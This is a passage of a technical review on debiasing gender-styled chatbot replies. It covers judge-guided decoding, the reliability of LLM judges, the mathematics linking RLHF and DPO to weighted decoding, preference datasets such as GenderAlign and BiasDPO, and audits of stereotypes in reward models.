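Reducing one problem can also increase another. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) found in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* that DExperts, the detoxification method that Tong and colleagues adapted, made GPT-2's text less toxic but more socially biased. Tong and colleagues tested whether reducing gender, racial or religious bias worsened the other two, and in most cases it did not.

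### A judge for every word

Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, used a large language model as a judge of each word in its context. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a word one score for fairness and another for fluency, both from 0 to 1. Raheem compared three ways of using it:

- Best-of-N: the generator proposes several words and the judge picks the best.
- Sequential: the judge criticises an unfair word and the generator revises it.
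- Constitutional: the generator checks its own word against eight written principles and revises it if necessary.

The main test used 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each with a missing word, covering eight kinds of bias. The table gives the mean fairness scores for the English sentences.

| Generator | No debiasing | Best-of-N | Sequential | Constitutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
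| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The Sequential method raised the score by up to 0.40 without reducing fluency. In Urdu, its gains were about 0.25 to 0.30. Best-of-N did worst. It is the closest of the three methods to weighted decoding, because it reselects among words the generator already favours. The small models tended to produce nearly the same word several times, so the judge had no meaningfully different options to choose from.

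These gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini both judged the revisions and graded the final results. The Sequential method keeps a revision only if the judge gives it a higher combined score for fairness and fluency, so that score could not fall except through random variation in the judge's answers. The Constitutional method has the same weakness. Raheem describes its revision loop as independent of the judge, but the published algorithm uses the judge's scores to choose which revisions to keep. DASC's evaluation had a similar flaw. Raheem acknowledges that the judge had both roles and that there was no human evaluation.

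One example suggests that the judge was rewarding counter-stereotypical pronouns. A prompt describes a new lead surgeon walking into an operating room, where the nurses look to someone for guidance. Without debiasing, GPT-4o-mini continued with "him" and got a fairness score of 0.30. With the Sequential method, it wrote "her" and got 1.00. The prompt doesn't give the surgeon's gender, so neither pronoun is wrong. A chatbot that always wrote "her" would get a perfect score on this prompt, even though it would still be making a fixed assumption about the surgeon's gender.

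Stereotypes are harder to penalise than toxicity because a single sentence about a male surgeon is not a stereotype, whereas a single sentence can be toxic. Yang and colleagues formally define toxicity as a property of a text, and social bias as a difference between the distributions of text for different groups. Their method estimates the link between each possible next word and gender, and intervenes only when the difference between the genders exceeds a threshold. As it stands, the method is unsuitable for generating text in a gendered style, because it would also weaken the link between "my wife" and a male speaker. But the threshold is a good idea, and a developer could apply it to occupations alone.

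Raheem also tested longer text, generating 20 words for each of ten English prompts. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with the two revision methods. The smaller models' fluency dropped sharply, in one case to 0.14, apparently because stopping at every word disrupted their sentences.

To save computation, Raheem added a gate, in which the generator makes a quick yes-or-no check of whether a word could reinforce a stereotype. The gate flagged 13% of words for GPT-4o-mini, 6.5% for Qwen, 19.5% for Llama and 95% for Gemma, where it saved no computation. A low rate doesn't show that the gate worked well, because Raheem did not check which stereotyped words it let through. Even for GPT-4o-mini, the gate roughly doubled the generator's work in the Sequential method, from 1.08 to 2.21 passes per word, though it more than halved the calls to the judge.

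### Reducing the risk of a biased judge

A judge that decides whether a word is stereotyped is a classifier, and it may have learned the same associations that the annotators hold. The first precaution is to grade the results with something other than the classifier that guided the decoding. Tong and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. GPT-2 Small's stereotype score fell from 62.7 to 58.1 when they trained their small models on the Reddit sentences, but to 46.6 when they trained them on StereoSet, the dataset used to calculate the score. Some other measures also improved, so the StereoSet sentences may be better training data, but Tong and colleagues warn of overfitting to the test.

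Repeating an evaluation with a judge from another model family takes little effort. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced GPT-4o with a Qwen model and found similar gender differences, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. It also replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones, which hardly changed the results, so explicit gender words did not sway the judge much. Neither check can rule out a stereotype that both models share, and for gender style a developer would also need to swap the occupations.

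Comparing judge models with human annotators gives better evidence. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a study of gender bias, two judge models and four human annotators labelled 100 stories on three measures: Status Allocation, Stereoscopicity and Main Character. The judges matched the annotators' majority label 69% to 86% of the time, depending on the measure and the judge. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. However, both annotators co-wrote the paper, and people can agree because they share a stereotype.

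Even a judge that ranks texts correctly may exaggerate the differences between them. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people gave higher bias ratings than the judge to texts the judge scored as mild, and slightly lower ratings to texts it scored as severe. If Raheem's judge behaves similarly, a gain of 0.40 would look smaller to human readers. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that changing only the spelling and punctuation of texts can make judges find bias where there was none, which is a concern for informal chat.

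*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes several ways to make judges more reliable, including combining the judgements of several models and training a judge on examples with deliberately inserted biases. A developer using DASC could avoid most of the reliability problem by not using a judge during generation. Exempting occupations from the gender classifier requires only a reviewed list, and a program can then count those occupations in male and female replies to the same messages. A judge would be useful afterwards to search the replies for stereotypes the list had missed, and people would check a sample of both the replies it flagged and those it passed.

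## Preference-based fine-tuning and audits of reward models

Fine-tuning on human feedback is the third remedy proposed for DASC's stereotyped replies. A developer collects pairs of replies in which people prefer the less stereotyped one, then trains the chatbot to write more like the preferred replies. The published trials used ordinary language models that have no gender style. These models became better at rejecting sexist claims, but the link between gender and occupation weakened only modestly. The method is also mathematically close to weighted decoding, so a biased reward model can bring the stereotype back.

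For gender style, each pair would contain two replies to the same message in the same requested style. If a user asks a male-style chatbot about its job, one reply might be "I'm a soldier" and the other "I'm a teacher, and so is my wife". An annotator told to avoid stereotypes would choose the second.

### Two ways to train on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The first stage trains a reward model to give each reply x a score, r(x). The difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose:

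P(people prefer x₁ to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If x₁ scores 2.2 higher than x₂, the formula predicts that people will prefer x₁ 90% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)), where x⁺ is the preferred reply in a pair and x⁻ is the rejected one.

In the second stage, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to maximise this objective:

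average of r(x) − β · KL(p, p₀)

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy of the original. KL(p, p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[p(x)/p₀(x)] over the replies that p generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart, and β sets how heavily this counts against the reward. (The scores and probabilities also depend on the user's message, which the formulas leave out.)

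Without the KL penalty, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring reply, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The 2020 chatbot that kept adding "I like him" to its female-style replies may have been a mild case of this.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues instead use the language model's own change in probability, β log[p(x)/p₀(x)], as the score. Substituting this into the reward model's training loss gives:

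−log σ(β log[p(x⁺)/p₀(x⁺)] − β log[p(x⁻)/p₀(x⁻)])

Training starts with p equal to p₀, where the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one reduces the loss only to 0.626, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than standard RLHF and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue.

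### Fine-tuning as weighted decoding of whole replies

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. Since the divergence is itself an average over the replies that p generates, the whole objective is a single average, which rearranges to:

average of [r(x) − β log(p(x)/p₀(x))] = β log Z − β · KL(p, p\*)

where p\*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. A divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when KL(p, p\*) is zero, which means that p equals p\*.

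Now suppose the reward is the logarithm of an attribute classifier's probability, r(x) = log P(a | x). The solution becomes:

p\*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · P(a | x)^(1/β)

This is the weighted decoding formula applied to complete replies, with α = 1/β. With the earlier scores of 0.9 for "soldier" and 0.1 for "nurse", the odds are again 9 to 1 at β = 1 and 81 to 1 at β = 0.5. Fine-tuning on a biased reward therefore reproduces the original bias, and the developer can no longer reduce it by lowering α, because it is now in the model's weights.

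Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning and decoding methods as two ways of approximating the same target distribution. They distinguish choosing a bad target from approximating a good one badly. A reward that encodes a stereotype defines a bad target, so better training only reproduces the stereotype more faithfully.

Token-by-token weighting and whole-reply weighting give the same result at α = 1 if the classifier predicts the finished reply's score perfectly, but they differ at higher strengths. Suppose one opening word leads half the time to a reply that scores 0.9 for male and half the time to one that scores 0.1, while another always leads to a reply that scores 0.5. Both average 0.5, so token-by-token weighting treats them alike. Weighting whole replies at α = 2 averages the squared scores, which are 0.41 and 0.25, and so raises the first word's probability relative to the second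 by a factor of 1.64. Strong fine-tuning on a biased reward could therefore favour openings that can lead to a stereotyped ending.

Real training may stop well short of this solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that results about the limit of training only suggest what happens in practice, where developers often stop early instead of relying on the penalty.

The formula also shows how easily preferences can overcorrect. Suppose a chatbot set to male style mentions being a soldier three times as often as being a teacher, and the developer wants the reverse, which means changing the odds by a factor of nine. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply, so the tuned model multiplies its original odds by those preference odds to the power of 1/β. At β = 1, annotators would have to choose the teacher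 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, about 55% would be enough. If annotators always rejected the soldier reply, the optimal tuned model would never claim to be a soldier.

The goal is for soldiers to appear about equally often in male-style and female-style replies. A preference between two replies expresses this poorly, so the pairs should include female-style replies in which the soldier is preferred and male-style replies in which annotators accept a soldier because the conversation calls for it.

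### Trials aimed at gender bias

DASC's developers cite *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) for this remedy, but the paper gives little evidence that it reduces gender bias. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with feedback from about 40 contractors. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. However, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on CrowS-Pairs or on WinoGender, whose sentences about occupations differ only in a pronoun.

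When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT scored as more biased on the measure Ouyang and colleagues used. That measure counts any strong preference between two sentences as bias, even one against the stereotype, and they suspected that the instruction had simply made the model more certain. Their training also did not target gender bias. Annotators put helpfulness first, and most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, so nothing would have filtered out that contractor's own stereotypes.

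In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a set of 8,000 preference pairs about gender. They collected sexist statements and passages about gender differences, most of them from a Chinese corpus, and had GPT-3.5 write a question on each topic and an unbiased answer. A version of Llama 2 without safety training wrote the rejected answer. Three human evaluators found that 99.7% of the preferred answers were free of gender bias. Only 50.4% of the rejected ones were biased, so about half of the pairs mainly train the model for general answer quality.

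The researchers used DPO with β = 0.1 to fine-tune two sizes of Llama 2, and compared the results with those from training on 45,000 pairs from a public harmlessness dataset. In that dataset, 293 of the 3,154 examples relevant to gender bias had a biased answer marked as preferred.

The table gives their results on three tests. In the first, people ranked three answers to each held-out question by how little gender bias they contained, and the best answer got 3 points. BBQ is a multiple-choice test, and the bias score shown covers only the questions that lack the information needed to answer them. The last column gives the average absolute correlation on WinoGender between the probability of a female pronoun and the share of women in the occupation. Lower is better in the last two columns.

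| Model and training pairs | Human ranking | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias | Pronoun–occupation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 1.58 | 27.9% | 2.2 | 0.434 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmlessness | 1.91 | 33.1% | 1.3 | 0.361 |
| Llama 2 7B, GenderAlign | 2.51 | 30.7% | 0.3 | 0.372 |
| Llama 2 13B, none | 1.64 | 39.0% | 2.5 | 0.592 |
| Llama 2 13B, harmlessness | 2.01 | 40.4% | 3.3 | 0.686 |
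| Llama 2 13B, GenderAlign | 2.35 | 39.2% | 1.7 | 0.546 |

The human rankings improved most, but they used questions from the same dataset as the training pairs. The BBQ scores are hard to interpret because none of the 7B models beat the 33% accuracy expected from guessing among three answers. A low bias score may therefore partly mean that the model was answering at random.

The correlation in the last column is the measure closest to DASC's problem, and GenderAlign reduced it by only 8% in the larger model and 14% in the smaller one. In a typical training pair, someone asks whether it is normal for women to do the cooking, and the rejected answer agrees. Learning to disagree with such a claim doesn't directly teach a model to stop associating nurses with women, so the small reductions make sense.

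Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also compared training sets of 1,000 pairs each. Sets with GenderAlign's broader mix of stereotypes, workplace sexism and other biases led to better human rankings than sets made up mostly of discriminatory language. A dataset for gender style would presumably need many pairs about occupations.

A second trial improved BBQ scores with a much smaller dataset. For *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) wrote about 1,100 pairs on gender, race and religion, some with help from GPT-4, and used them to fine-tune Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on BBQ's gender questions rose from 60% to 68%. On BOLD, which measures the toxicity of open-ended text, the gender score barely changed, from 0.031 to 0.030, and the scores for race and religion got worse.

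In one of Allam's training examples, the question is whether "he" or "she" should refer to a nurse, and the preferred answer is that one can't tell. BBQ gives credit for the same kind of answer, which may explain why the model improved on BBQ but not in free text. Allam also used the overall BBQ score to choose the best version of the method. That version was IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of pushing them apart without limit. Answering that one can't tell doesn't work for a chatbot with a character, which still has to state its occupation.

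Later work applies DPO to narrower tasks. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to rewrite biased sentences while keeping their meaning. A developer could use such a model to produce the preferred text in each gender-style pair. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies DPO to gender alone to study how this affects bias against other groups. That is a sensible concern given the worse BOLD scores for race and religion.

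### Stereotypes in existing reward models

A developer who chooses RLHF could save effort by using an existing reward model, but many of these favour gender stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. Sixteen were dedicated reward models. Most of the others were language models trained with DPO or a similar method, and their scores were based on how much that training changed the probability they gave a text.

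On StereoSet, 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models gave significantly higher scores to sentences with gender stereotypes than to their opposites, and none did the reverse. The counts were the same for occupational stereotypes. The table shows the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined most closely, with log-odds converted to percentages. In the last three columns, 50% means no preference.

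| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gender stereotype scored higher | Occupational stereotype scored higher | "She" scored higher than "he" on WinoGender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 63% | 61% | 47% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 64% | 58% | 27% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 67% | 61% | 51% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 52% | 48% | 60% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 64% | 60% | 65% |

ArmoRM looks the most neutral on WinoGender and the most stereotyped on StereoSet, but the two tests measure different things. The WinoGender score here is the overall balance between "he" and "she", regardless of occupation, so a reward model that always chose "he" for surgeons and "she" for nurses could score exactly 50% if the list contained equal numbers of each. GenderAlign's correlation with the share of women in each occupation would detect that pattern.

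WinoGender results were also unstable. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of choices and moved Skywork from 27% to 39%. Rerunning identical inputs in different batch sizes changed 2% to 20% of choices. The StereoSet results for gender and occupation were more stable, keeping the same direction wherever they differed from zero.

StereoSet's occupational items concern what people in a job, such as mathematicians, are like, not whether they are men or women. Neither test therefore shows directly whether a reward model favours male soldiers.

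Reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench, the standard test for such models, did not show less gender bias. Across the 24 models with a published score, the rank correlation between that score and avoidance of gender stereotypes was −0.37. This result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07) and mostly reflected a difference between types of model, so it does not establish that higher-scoring models are more biased. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. The higher-ranked models did avoid racial and religious stereotypes more often.

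The DPO-trained models' scores on gender stereotypes clustered near zero. These scores measure how much training changed a sentence's probability relative to the original model, so a score near zero means that training left the original preference about the same. A model that was stereotyped before training could still be stereotyped afterward.

Some reward models avoided stereotypes by favouring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an unrelated sentence higher than a sensible but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, and OffsetBias-8B, trained on debiased data, did so in 69%. A chatbot tuned on such scores might change the subject when a user asked about its job. The problem may be partly an artefact of the test, because InternLM2-7B scored the sensible sentence higher 87% of the time when the prompt included an instruction to continue the text.

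An earlier audit found less agreement among models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven older reward models on BBQ and StereoSet, and each showed a different pattern. On StereoSet, two preferred stereotyped sentences, while three others were about equally likely to choose the stereotype, its opposite or an absurd unrelated sentence. Those three may have looked unbiased only because they failed to capture the sentences' meaning.

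Elle also compared the models' scores with answers to American opinion surveys. The scores matched some demographic groups' answers more closely than others, in a fairly consistent order across models, and the closest match was with people from the South with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's views, and it made two of the models more likely to reward stereotypes. Developers are therefore unlikely to fix a reward model just by specifying in the prompt whose views its scores should reflect.

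Careful preference data may not be enough either, because a reward model starts out as a language model and keeps some of that model's associations. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, one Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, while a Gemma-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, scored variations of "Love" highest.

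More generally, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models under identical conditions. The gap narrowed as they added data and closed at roughly 100,000 preferences, but that was not enough when Qwen was the starting model.

This study did not measure gender bias, although achievement and relationships are close to stereotypes of men and women. Its results suggest that 8,000 pairs, let alone 1,100, might be too few to remove inherited associations. But Christian and colleagues used general preference data, and pairs that target one stereotype should remove it more efficiently.

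### What a score predicts about generated text

None of these three audits used the reward models to train a chatbot and then examined its replies. The solution for RLHF shows what their results can predict:

odds of x₁ against x₂ after tuning = original odds × exp([r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β)

A higher score for the stereotyped reply always shifts the odds towards it, by an amount that depends on the difference in scores and on β. A difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1 but only by 1.1 at β = 1. The percentages in the table above count how often one sentence scored higher, however small the difference, so they don't measure how much tuning would change the text. Raw differences also aren't comparable between reward models, since each has its own scale.

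The chatbot's probability of writing a sentence before fine-tuning also matters. A reward model might strongly favour a sentence that the chatbot would almost never write, and an audit of prewritten sentences would give that preference the same weight as any other.

Biased scores can affect output. In the earlier experiment, reward models trained on stereotyped job preferences passed the stereotype on to language models. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that reward models for images scored men and women most differently for stereotyped occupations such as nurse, receptionist and handyman, and that optimising images for these scores shifted the apparent gender of the people in them.

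*When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), which audits models that make decisions about people, recommends testing the deployed version of a model with several wordings, in the way its application uses it. To apply this to gender style, a developer could swap the occupations in the chatbot's real replies and compare the scores in both styles. The developer could then count occupations before and after tuning to see whether the scores had predicted the change.

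### Tuning a chatbot that a biased classifier still steers

Fine-tuning the language model does not change the classifier in a system like FUDGE, which would go on multiplying the tuned model's probabilities by its own scores. The effect on the difference between male and female style follows from the formula for weighted decoding:

(odds of soldier against nurse in male style) / (the same odds in female style) = [P(male | soldier) / P(male | nurse)]^α / [P(female | soldier) / P(female | nurse)]^α

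The language model's probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two odds, so tuning the language model cannot change this ratio as long as the classifier stays the same and the language model's input does not include the requested style. With the same scores as before, mirrored for female style, the ratio is 81 at α = 1, or 6,561 in a system that adds logits.

Suppose the original language model gives "soldier" and "nurse" equal probability, and steering makes "soldier" nine times as likely as "nurse" in male style and "nurse" nine times as likely as "soldier" in female style. The developer then tunes the language model until "nurse" is nine times as likely as "soldier" before steering. With steering, the two words are now equally likely in male style, but the bias in female style is worse, with "nurse" 81 times as likely as "soldier".

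*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reported a more encouraging result after applying DPO with the GenderAlign pairs to three newer models, two from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. The models' answers to ambiguous questions became less biased, even when the prompt included retrieved documents that contained stereotypes. But retrieved documents are part of the model's input, so it can learn to disregard them. Weighted decoding applies the classifier's scores after the language model has calculated its probabilities, so the model cannot respond to them.

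Preference training can work if it also changes the classifier. A developer could calculate the DPO loss from the steered probabilities, using preference pairs for both styles, and train the classifier along with the language model. This would have much the same effect as correcting the labels, because the preference pairs would act as new labels. In Director and DASC, the classifier shares most of its network with the language model, so even ordinary fine-tuning could change the classifier's scores, though not necessarily in the right direction.

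The developer could also drop the classifier and put the requested style in the prompt or in a control code. The language model's word probabilities would then depend on the style, and training on the preference pairs could make soldiers less common among its male characters and more common among its female ones.
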